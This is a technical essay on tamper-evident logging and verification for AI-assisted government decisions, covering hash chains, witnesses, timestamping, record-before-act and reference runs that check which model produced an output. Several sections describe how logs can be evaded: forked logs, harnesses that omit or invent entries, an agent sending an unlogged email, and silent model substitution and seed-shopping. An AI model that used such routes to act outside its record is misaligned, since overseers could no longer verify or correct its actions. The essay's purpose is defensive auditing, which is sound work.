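An operator can delete the newest entries undetected if nobody outside yet holds a head that covers them. If the agency lodges its head at 6 p.m., an administrator can delete the afternoon's entries at 5 p.m. and continue the log from where it stood at lunchtime. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge that the hash-chained audit list in *PerceptFence*, their design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, does not reveal this kind of deletion.

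Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions, tampering at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the change to the last entry each time, because no later hash depended on that entry. Adding Merkle trees over sealed batches of 100 entries raised detection to ten out of ten. These figures overstate how well the chain detects tampering, because the simulated attacker did not rebuild the later hashes, which a dishonest operator would do.

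The agency can limit this risk by lodging heads often and on a fixed schedule, each with a count of the entries so far. If it spreads its 20,000 claims over a ten-hour day, an hourly head leaves up to 2,000 entries exposed, and a head every minute leaves about 33. With a fixed schedule, the ombudsman also knows something is wrong when a head doesn't arrive. The agency could also send each claimant a signed receipt with the decision letter, so that she has evidence if her entry later disappears.

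An operator can also keep two versions of the log. The agency could show the ombudsman one in which the caseworker took twenty minutes and show the court another, each with valid hashes, signatures and consistency proofs. In the same experiment, neither the chain nor the trees detected any of these forked logs. The researchers detected forks only when they compared them with roots they had published elsewhere.

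The usual solution is to have witnesses, independent parties that store or countersign log heads. A witness should do this only after checking a consistency proof from the last head it accepted. If the agency has five witnesses and a court accepts only heads with three countersignatures, two conflicting heads would need six countersignatures in total. At least one witness would therefore have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. The five witnesses could be an ombudsman, a national audit office, a university, a newspaper and a claimants' charity. Each would receive only a root hash, a count and a short proof, so none would see personal data.

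Agencies can also help detect changes to one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that write each other's latest chain values into their own logs, so anyone who rewrites one log also has to rewrite the others to avoid detection. Forty local councils could do this cheaply, but the protection would be weaker if they all answered to the same minister.

### Backdating and stolen keys

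The agency's waiver for the missing test expired on 30 June. In September, with an appeal pending, a manager might write an extension and date it 25 June. A hash of the extension can show whether someone later changed the date, but not whether the date was true when the manager typed it.

Log heads held outside the agency can reveal backdating. If September's head covers the extension but July's does not, the agency added the extension after July's head, whatever date it bears. A trusted timestamp serves the same purpose for a single document. The agency sends the document's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both. This shows that the document existed by that time, but the document could be much older. To show that a document is no older than a certain moment, its author has to include something unpredictable from that moment, such as the latest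 countersigned log head.

Anyone who steals the agency's signing key can sign false heads, including backdated ones. They still can't alter the heads that witnesses already hold, so a witness that stores copies of heads offers more protection than one that only countersigns them.

Forward-secure logging limits the damage in another way. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine uses a fresh secret key for every entry. It computes an authentication code (a keyed hash) over the chain value with the current key Aⱼ, and then replaces the key:

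Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

The machine destroys Aⱼ immediately. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ and can calculate every later key from it, but cannot reverse the hash to get A₅₀₀. The attacker can therefore delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The scheme does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the attacker can then make the machine log anything.

To check the log, a trusted outside machine holds the first key, A₀, and recomputes the later ones. This is a weak safeguard for a public body because the agency could also keep A₀ and rewrite the whole log. Crosby and Wallach criticize schemes of this kind for assuming that the operator stays honest until somebody breaks in. Their own design assumes that the operator may be dishonest from the start, which is the right assumption for an agency defending its decision in court. Forward security is still worth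 adding to protect against outsiders.

### Anchoring in a public ledger

Instead of choosing witnesses, the agency could publish its heads in a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single party can easily rewrite. Engineers call this anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system computes a Merkle root for each batch of entries, hashes that root together with the previous batch's result, and puts only the new 32-byte result in the ledger.

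They project from a trial on a test network that 1,000 such anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. At those prices, an hourly anchor would cost the agency about $60,000 a year on Ethereum and about $20 a year on the cheaper network.

The best argument for anchoring is that it works even if the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Two governments disputing an automated border decision, for example, may have no ombudsman in common. Anchors also remain in place if a government replaces its ombudsman, its auditors and the head of its statistics office in one term.

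Most public bodies already answer to courts and auditors, so they don't have this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log (an append-only public log with Merkle proofs) or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. They did not test their system against either.

With anchoring, the ledger holds only a hash, so the lawyer still depends on the agency, or on an outside copy, for the record and the proof. She must also know which ledger account is officially the agency's, because otherwise the agency could anchor two different logs from two accounts. The agency can also delay an anchor that would embarrass it, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching. A daily anchor on a low-fee network is a reasonable extra copy of the hash if the log has witnesses, but without them the lawyer relies on a public record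 that perhaps nobody reads.

### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses a system like this on a large scale. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Certificate authorities, most of them private companies, issue these certificates. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

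Certificate Transparency makes certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue. Nordberg (2014) explains in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, that it uses the Merkle trees Crosby and Wallach describe. An authority submits each certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it within a set time, typically a day. Chrome, Safari and, since 2025, Firefox reject certificates that lack promises from at least two logs. Domain owners and monitoring services search the logs for wrongly issued certificates.

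In 2015, Google used Certificate Transparency logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Further investigation found many more improper certificates, and by the end of 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system.

In 2020 intruders reached the signing key of a certificate log run by the company DigiCert, and browsers stopped accepting new promises from that log to record certificates. Websites kept working because their certificates also had promises from other logs.

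Logging certificates did not guarantee that anyone would check them. From February 2024 the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which specialises in internet security, did not notice them until September 2025. A benefits claimant without that expertise has little chance of policing a log alone.

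A government decision log also lacks several conditions that make the web's system work:

- Browsers reject an unlogged certificate, whereas an unlogged refusal still stops the claimant's money. The next section covers decisions that never reach the log.
- Certificates are public, so anyone can search all of them. Benefit claims are private.
- Google knows at once that it did not request a certificate for google.com. A claimant who sees a score of 0.81 can't tell whether it is right.
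- Certificate authorities depend on logs that other organisations also run. The agency would probably run its own.
- Browser makers can ruin an authority by withdrawing trust. Claimants can't take their claims to another benefits agency.

Legislation could supply some of these. A rule that a refusal has no legal effect without a receipt countersigned by witnesses would protect claimants roughly as browsers protect web users. Individual claimants won't monitor the log, so a public body could pay a claimants' organisation to do it.

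### Records that have to last for decades

The appeal over housing support may finish within a year, but such disputes can last decades. From about 2000, courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, and Parliament quashed convictions in 2024. A judge in 2050 may have to decide whether to trust a record from 2026.

Signatures become less reliable over time because the certificate behind a signing key expires, the company that issued it may close, and mathematicians may find a way to forge the signature. Hash functions also weaken, though usually more slowly. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey included the cipher DES and the hash function SHA-1 among their examples of suitable components. A purpose-built machine broke a DES key that same year, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

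Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. A dishonest operator who can make collisions could prepare a harmless and a damaging version of a record, log their shared hash, and decide later which version to present. Finding a new document to match an existing hash is much harder, so an honestly written record stays safe for longer.

### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

In 2026 AI systems made the weakening of signature schemes over time an urgent problem. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the company's Mythos Preview model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a new signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No production system was using HAWK, but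 an agency that had adopted it early as its only signature scheme would have had to replace the signature on every log head.

The PostQuantum.com article also covers two factoring records set in quick succession. RSA signatures are secure because splitting a large number into its prime factors is difficult. RSA-896 is a challenge number 896 bits long, while keys in ordinary use have at least 2,048 bits. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The records therefore do not put a 2,048-bit signature within reach, unless someone has a better method.

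The cryptography used to make changes to a log detectable may itself have weaknesses. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to withstand quantum computers) by mid-2027. They do not name the affected algorithms, and the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that they leave open whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. Ethereum accounts use similar signatures, which is another reason not to rely on a ledger alone.

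In a press release, the US National Security Agency calls the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (NSA, 2026). But in a joint statement, the agency and two other federal bodies say they see no "immediate and widespread threat" (reported in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The evidence about hashes is fairly reassuring, though indirect. The companies say that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. One of these, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, and SHA-256 is one of the options. A general break of SHA-256 would therefore have broken part of that standard. However, SLH-DSA is designed to withstand some kinds of collision that would undermine a log.

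The new standards are also open to some doubt. In late November, Anthropic published separate results on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that they do not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The group still expects attacks to improve, and recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that one scheme can be replaced quickly.

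A decision log can follow this advice easily because it needs few signatures. The agency could sign each hourly head twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA. Even the most compact SLH-DSA signatures take nearly 8 kilobytes each, which would be a nuisance on every web connection, but 24 of them add less than 200 kilobytes a day. If a forger later breaks one scheme, the other still protects the signed heads. If both fail, the hashes and the witnesses' stored copies still protect the old entries.

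### Timestamping again

Old signatures can outlive their algorithms if somebody renews the evidence in time. Suppose the agency obtains a timestamp T₁ in 2026 for a record R. In 2030, while experts still trust the first signature scheme, it obtains a second timestamp over the record and the first timestamp together, using a newer hash function and signature scheme:

T₁ = Sign₁(H₁(R), 2026)

T₂ = Sign₂(H₂(R, T₁), 2030)

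By 2050 anyone may be able to forge Sign₁, so a judge starts with T₂, which shows that R and T₁ both existed in 2030. Nobody could forge Sign₁ then, so T₁ is genuine, and R therefore existed in 2026. If Sign₂ is also becoming forgeable by 2050, the agency should already have added a third timestamp. It also has to keep the certificates that show which keys were valid at each date.

If the agency creates T₂ after the break, T₂ proves only that a possibly forged T₁ existed in 2030. The companies that found the December weaknesses have not said which algorithms are affected, so agencies with old RSA or elliptic-curve signatures have good reason to renew them now.

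If only the signature scheme is in doubt, one new timestamp on the latest log head renews the evidence for every entry beneath it. If the hash function is weak, the agency has to hash the original records again. At 500 megabytes a second, that would take about an hour and a half for the 2.6 terabytes of full records it accumulates in seven years. It can't rehash records it has deleted, and privacy rules on personal data raise the same problem.

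### What an unchanged entry proves

These methods start protecting an entry when somebody outside the agency holds a head that covers it. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an entry behaves correctly when submitting it, and they accept that a malicious submitter "could insert garbage". Suppose the agency's software recorded £200 of excess rent on that Monday when the true figure was £150. The lawyer's 480-byte proof would verify, every witness would confirm the head, and a carefully kept series of timestamps would let a judge in 2050 establish that the agency had logged £200. The judge would need other evidence, such as the tenancy agreement, to find out that the figure was wrong.

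## Making sure no decision goes unrecorded

An agency can also refuse a claim without writing a record. A hash chain cannot detect this, because nobody has changed or removed an entry. The chain check that Negi and Beshane built accepts even an empty list, so it would pass a day's log even if the agency had decided 20,000 claims that day and recorded none.

An auditor cannot confirm that a log is complete by checking only the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an AI agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and does not log it. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell which history happened. To rule out the third email, the auditor needs a record that the audited party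 did not write.

A log can omit events even when no one means to hide them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools on a language model's behalf and log what happened. One widely used harness accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the unmodified software left such gaps in 19 of 28 runs. The researchers also made another harness omit or invent entries in 28 runs, and its hash chain still verified every time.

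### Recording before acting

Many systems act first and write the record in the background, because this is faster. PayPal did this with the gateway that connects its staff and software to language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway kept usage records in a queue in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up, the program shut down, or a user disconnected early. The engineers moved the records to a log that the gateway's network software writes for every connection, so a crash now loses at most a few seconds of entries. That is acceptable for billing, but at the benefits agency the lost entries could include a decision to refuse someone benefits.

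To avoid the gap, the agency has to finish the record before the decision takes effect:

1. The scoring service works out the result.
2. It writes the decision record.
3. It waits for confirmation that the record is on disk.
4. It releases the result to the payment or letter system.

The third step is easy to overlook because databases and operating systems can report a write as finished while the data are still in memory, where a crash would erase them.

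If the service crashes before the record reaches the disk, there is no record but also no refusal. If it crashes after that but before the refusal letter is sent, the log contains a refusal that never took effect. The log is then inaccurate, but an auditor can see the record and ask what happened to the letter.

### Failing closed and failing open

Sooner or later the log will be unavailable when a decision is due. The system can then either block the action (fail closed) or let it proceed (fail open). If it fails open, it should leave a gap marker, a note that an action went ahead without the normal record. The marker must be stored somewhere that does not depend on the log, such as the disk of the computer that requested the action.

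The right choice depends on whether a delay or an unrecorded action would do more harm.

If the log is unavailable, a payment should normally fail closed, meaning it waits until it can be recorded. Most transfers can wait an hour, and the agency may struggle to recover a mistaken one. But if a claimant has no money for food, a caseworker should be able to make the payment by hand, with a gap marker to show that the log is missing an entry. Refusals can always fail closed, because a refusal a day late harms almost nobody.

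Police should not make an arrest based only on a computer's face match if the system can't record the match. A suspect may get away, but without a record nobody can later check whether the match justified the arrest. An officer who sees an assault has grounds that don't depend on the software and can make an arrest even when it isn't working.

For emergency decisions, such as sending an ambulance, the system should fail open, meaning it acts even if logging fails. A few minutes' delay can kill, and staff can use the gap marker to complete the record afterwards.

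### Testing the guarantee

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether a system that records first really keeps complete records when parts of it break. The system, Oathpost, decides whether AI agents may make particular tool calls. It saves each decision in a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

1. Every decision that a client received has exactly one record, with the same outcome.
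2. No request has more than one decision record.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that somebody sent.
4. The hash chain verifies.
5. Under fail-closed settings, a call runs only after a recorded approval. Under fail-open settings, every call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

The first three properties need a checker outside the system. Shaw's test program gave every request a unique number and kept its own list of requests and answers. The checker compared this list with the chain after each run.

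Shaw did 70 runs, five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five with no fault. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second. The faults included crashing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing its network connection, filling its storage, and killing the decision program. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. Every chain passed verification, and the checker found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request with two records and no record without a request.

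A checker that never finds anything may be broken, so Shaw also ran a weakened version of the system, in which the database confirmed writes before they reached the disk. Shaw crashed the database five times and lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified because they were shorter but otherwise intact.

The main runs also recorded decisions that did not reach the client in time. In 287 cases the chain held a decision but the client got no answer, and in one other case the client got an error. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after Oathpost's own client software would have stopped waiting, which it does after two seconds. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a recorded decision was received or carried out. To show that it had posted a refusal, the benefits agency would need a second entry from the letter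 system.

Shaw checked the fifth property in 20 further runs with 17,810 calls and found no violations. In 65 fail-open calls, the client timed out and acted while Oathpost was still deciding, which left both a decision record and a gap marker. Anyone who counts recorded and unrecorded actions separately will count those calls twice. Oathpost fails open by default, so a customer who never changes the setting doesn't get the stronger guarantee.

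These results are encouraging, but they all come from one laptop that was also doing other work. Shaw built both the system and the checker, and did not test a power cut or a dishonest operator. The checker found no missing decisions, but five runs per fault are too few to rule out a rare failure.

### What it costs

On that laptop, the software could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer's chain while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions. The limit applies to each customer separately because the software adds entries to a customer's chain one at a time.

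In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane measured how much forcing each record to disk slowed a prototype, also on a single computer. The prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it left records in memory for the operating system to save later, but only about 242 when it forced each record to disk before answering. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Extra processing threads did not help, since they all queued for the same log.

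Forcing records to disk slowed Shaw's system much less. Turning it off raised the median only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, because each entry also needed several exchanges with a database, which took longer than the disk write. An agency that logs to a database this way would gain very little speed by skipping the third step.

The agency's load is tiny by comparison. If all its claims arrive within eight hours, it has to record

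20,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 0.7 decisions a second

Shaw's median is more than 80 times that, and Beshane's slower figure is about 350 times. The agency's servers will differ from both machines, but speed is not a believable reason to act before recording. The agency should still keep the log close to the scoring service, because when Shaw added a tenth of a second to every exchange with the database, only about 1.1 decisions a second reached clients.

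A platform that ranks a billion posts a day makes about 11,600 decisions a second, far too many for one such chain. It could split the log into hundreds of chains, or write entries to disk in groups and release each result only after its group is saved. Shaw suggests both methods but has not measured either.

### Decisions made outside the system

Shaw assumes that every decision goes through the software that records it. Staff can easily break that assumption.

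In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a young child at risk, and the text played down the danger to the child. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, found that nearly 900 staff in the worker's department, almost 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website in six months. The department's logs recorded the visits but not what anyone had typed or received. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT in 100, though they sometimes disagreed about whether a strange passage came from a chatbot or from poor casework. The department also asked the 900 staff how they used such tools, but only ten replied.

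The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar sites for child protection staff. Blocking is sensible, but staff can still use these sites on a private phone. The worker wanted to save time, so an approved chatbot that keeps records would probably also help.

Informal messages can bypass a log just as easily. New Orleans required its police to send face images to trained examiners at a state centre and to report the searches to the city council. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that officers were also getting live alerts on their phones from a private camera network, Project NOLA. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, none of which appeared in the reports to the council. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, but Project NOLA's staff kept passing on suspects' locations by phone,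 text and email. The chief then asked the council to loosen the rules, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

New Orleans's top prosecutor compared a call from Project NOLA to a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window, and on that view there was nothing to log. A logging rule therefore has to cover any use of a model's output in an official decision, including output from a model that somebody else runs.

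A manual override is the simplest bypass. A supervisor opens the payment system, types "refused" and closes the claim, and the scoring service receives no record of it.

### No record number, no letter

The agency can block many of these routes when a decision takes effect. Zhao recommends sending important actions through a gateway that the agent does not control and checking the authorisation there. At the agency, the payment and letter systems would reject any instruction without a valid record number. To prevent staff from reusing a number, the systems should also look up the record and check that it concerns the same claim, gives the same outcome, and has not already authorised another payment or letter.

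The supervisor's override would then need its own record, with a name and a reason. But if a caseworker copied a chatbot's answer into the case system, the entry would still get a valid number, and the record would show the caseworker as the author of the text.

The payment system alone cannot reveal an unrecorded refusal, because a refused claim produces no payment. Checking letters helps only if the agency has to send them. A rule that a refusal has no legal effect without a numbered letter would close most of this gap, but the agency could still leave a claim undecided for months. *Decision Records* (2026), a proposal to the IETF, describes a similar problem in which a log that records only actions cannot show a permission that nobody used. The agency should therefore open a record when a claim arrives, so that an undecided claim shows up as an unfinished record.

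### Receipts for the people affected

The signed receipt in each decision letter can expose a missing record if it includes the record number, the outcome and a commitment to the full record. The claimant's lawyer can then demand the matching record and proof that it is in the log the witnesses have seen. Beshane's prototype gives client software similar receipts, which also show whether the record had reached the disk.

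Receipts work only if people check them. If a share p of claimants check, and the agency leaves out k records at random, the chance that at least one claimant notices is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten missing records and 1% of claimants checking, the chance of detection is about 10%. If 20% check, it is 89%. A claimants' charity could raise that share by checking receipts that people photograph and send in. An agency that hides its worst decisions is more likely to be caught than the formula implies, because the people affected are more likely to appeal.

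Some people will never get a receipt because they don't know a model was involved. In New Orleans, most of the detailed arrest records the Post obtained did not mention facial recognition.

### Comparing the log with other counts

An auditor can find missing records without anyone's complaint by comparing the log with counts kept by other organisations. Suppose that the agency decided all of Monday's claims on the same day:

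| Count | Who keeps it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | The company that hosts the online form | 20,000 |
| Payments made | The bank | 19,600 |
| Refusal letters posted | The printing firm | 400 |
| Decision records | The agency | 19,990 |

Ten records are missing. The auditor should match individual claim numbers in both directions, because the agency could bring the total back to 20,000 by adding ten invented records. A letter without a record points to an unrecorded decision, and a record without a letter or payment points to a decision that never took effect or never happened.

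Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on AI agents, using a second record kept outside the harness. The comparison detected 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In separate runs, the best AI reader given only the harness's own record noticed about half of the planted changes.

A mismatch between records can have several causes. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To determine which happened, the auditor needs further evidence, such as a record of which program sent each email.

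The other counts must also come from sources independent of the agency. The hosting company and the printing firm both work for it, so the bank's figures are more trustworthy. In New Orleans, police records showed one arrest from official face searches since October 2022, while Project NOLA claimed its cameras had led to at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The gap was a strong sign of unreported use, but nobody could verify Project NOLA's figure because the city kept no count and Project NOLA published no full list.

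Finally, somebody has to test the comparison. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI system in which 67 automatic checks passed for months without testing anything, because their code was in a field that the software never read. Deliberate sabotage exposed the fault when it failed to trigger an alarm. The agency's auditor could test the comparison in the same way by occasionally submitting a test claim, withholding its record, and checking whether anyone reports the record missing.

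## Checking which model ran by running it again

The decision record for the refused claim contains a hash of the scoring model's weights. The agency's software copies that hash from a settings file. If an engineer loads different weights and doesn't update the file, every later record will contain the wrong hash, and the log will still pass every test for tampering and completeness.

With language models, the provider also has a financial reason to switch. Large models are expensive to run, and a cheaper one often writes letters that look much the same. Providers commonly save money through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the output of Meta's published weights. Eleven of the services produced measurably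 different text. Some differences are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the company's software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

A checker can test whether the record identifies the right model with a reference run, which repeats the recorded inference on equipment the checker trusts. If the archived model produces the recorded output from the recorded inputs, the record is probably right.

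### Fixing the model and the seed in advance

The order of the steps matters:

1. Before the model goes into service, the agency publishes a commitment to the weights, the software and the settings, including the threshold and the prompt template.
2. It deposits copies of all of these with someone else, such as the national audit office.
3. It agrees a rule for generating random seeds.
4. It logs each decision and lodges the log head with its witnesses.
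5. The checker then picks decisions from the log, repeats them with the archived copies and compares the results.

An agency that committed to its weights only after the appeal could look for weights that produce the same score. This is easy in the toy model, where three moves also come to 0.81 if each move adds 0.27 and rent adds nothing.

The seed needs the same care. Suppose the language model gives the real reason for a refusal in 19 letters out of 20 and a vague one in the twentieth. An official who prefers the vague letter, and can choose the seed, could try a hundred seeds and send the letter that suits. The chance of getting at least one vague letter is

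1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A reference run would confirm that letter, because the model really did write it with that seed. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that records the seed and the sampling rules in a receipt for every answer, which makes the answer checkable but leaves users free to try again with another seed. For official decisions, somebody else should supply the randomness. The ombudsman could publish a random number b each morning, and the software could compute the seed for claim number n as

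seed = H(b, n)

If the company that hosts the online form assigns the claim numbers, the official gets one seed per claim.

### Repeating a score

The scoring model is easy to check because a laptop can recompute all 20,000 of a day's scores in seconds. The results should match the recorded scores exactly. The archive has to include the versions of the software libraries and the code that prepares the inputs, such as the step that subtracts the local average rent. A different library version might change a score in the sixteenth decimal place, which matters only for a claim almost exactly on the threshold. Any larger mismatch means the model, the inputs or the code differed from what the agency recorded.

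### Why a language model's output varies

A language model can give different answers to the same question even with randomness switched off. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test that asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

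The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000, 4 and 4 have two different sums:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line, the calculator rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice. In the second, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time. Occasionally two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny rounding difference then decides which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

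Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different outputs for the same input mainly because servers handle many customers' requests together in batches of varying size. The GPU software splits up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch, so the wording of the claimant's letter may depend on how busy the provider was that Monday. The lab also found that a common explanation, that the GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

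Results also depend on the hardware. *EigenAI* reports identical results from 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, but differences of about one part in ten million between that type and an older one. The number of GPUs can also change the response, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

### What repeatable output costs

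A provider can make its output repeatable by using batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the same prompt. In a separate speed test, the normal software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55 and an improved version took 42.

SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, now has a repeatable mode of this kind. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found it 24% to 36% slower than the normal mode. It also slowed requests from customers who had not asked for it. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to go through the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%.

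Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens quickly in the normal way, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups that always add numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch and generates the rest again. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through this check, and in the same test of 11 requests the total output stayed within 3% of normal. A provider could use it for benefit letters without its other customers noticing.

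Reported slowdowns from batch-invariant kernels vary widely. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured speed losses of up to 74% on much larger models, and recovered much of that by padding every batch to the same size. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek calls the overhead of its own batch-invariant kernels negligible when the model is generating text. The difference hardly matters for the agency. If its 400 letters a day have 300 tokens each, a system generating even 415 tokens a second would finish them all in about five minutes. Gond and colleagues measured that speed in SGLang's slow case, though on a small model.

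An auditor should still test any product that a supplier describes as deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every test with a small Llama model, but all four gave mismatches with a small Gemma model, for instance when the software reused stored work from an earlier request. The researchers' own engine, which comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

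Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the fast kernels in place and records whatever determines the order of addition. The provider has to log five things:

- the exact type of GPU
- the weights, in the number format actually used
- how it divided the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the size of the batch at every step

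With these fixed, unmodified software gave bit-for-bit identical results, except with certain kernels for heavily quantised models. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it adds one whole number per token, which is less than a kilobyte for a 300-token letter. The agency can't collect any of this information itself, so its contract with the provider has to require it.

### Comparing outputs that nearly match

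Most providers record neither batch sizes nor GPU types, and a checker may have different equipment anyway. The checker therefore has to accept small differences and set a limit on their size. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for this, which compares the recorded text with a reference run that uses the same seed.

It relies on the way common server software picks a token. The model gives every possible next token i a raw score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The software generates a random number gᵢ for each token from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

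zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The checker works through the letter as follows:

1. Feed the recorded prompt and the finished letter into a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in one pass.
2. Regenerate the random numbers from the recorded seed and compute the totals.
3. At each position, find the token v with the highest total. Subtract the total of the token r that the letter really contains:

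   δ = z(v) − z(r)

4. Cap very large values of δ, then average over many tokens.
5. Compare this average with averages from runs that the checker knows to be honest.

If the letter contains the token the checker expected, δ is zero. The next table shows an invented example for the word after "We have refused your claim because you", at the recorded temperature of 0.7.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total z | δ if the letter contains this token |
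|---|---|---|---|---|
| did | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.14 | 0 |
| failed | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.07 | 0.07 |
| lied | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.14 |

Rounding could easily turn "did" into "failed", but is very unlikely to turn it into "lied". The checker averages the gaps because honest runs occasionally produce a large one. It follows the recorded letter instead of writing a new one, so an early difference doesn't distort everything after it.

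Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models. They report that over 98% of tokens matched between provider and checker, although their detailed results for honest set-ups range from 95% to almost 100%. A high match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the next token in ordinary prose is often nearly certain. Runs with the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85% of tokens, and versions quantised to 4 bits matched on 92% to 93%. The size of the mismatches is more informative than their number.

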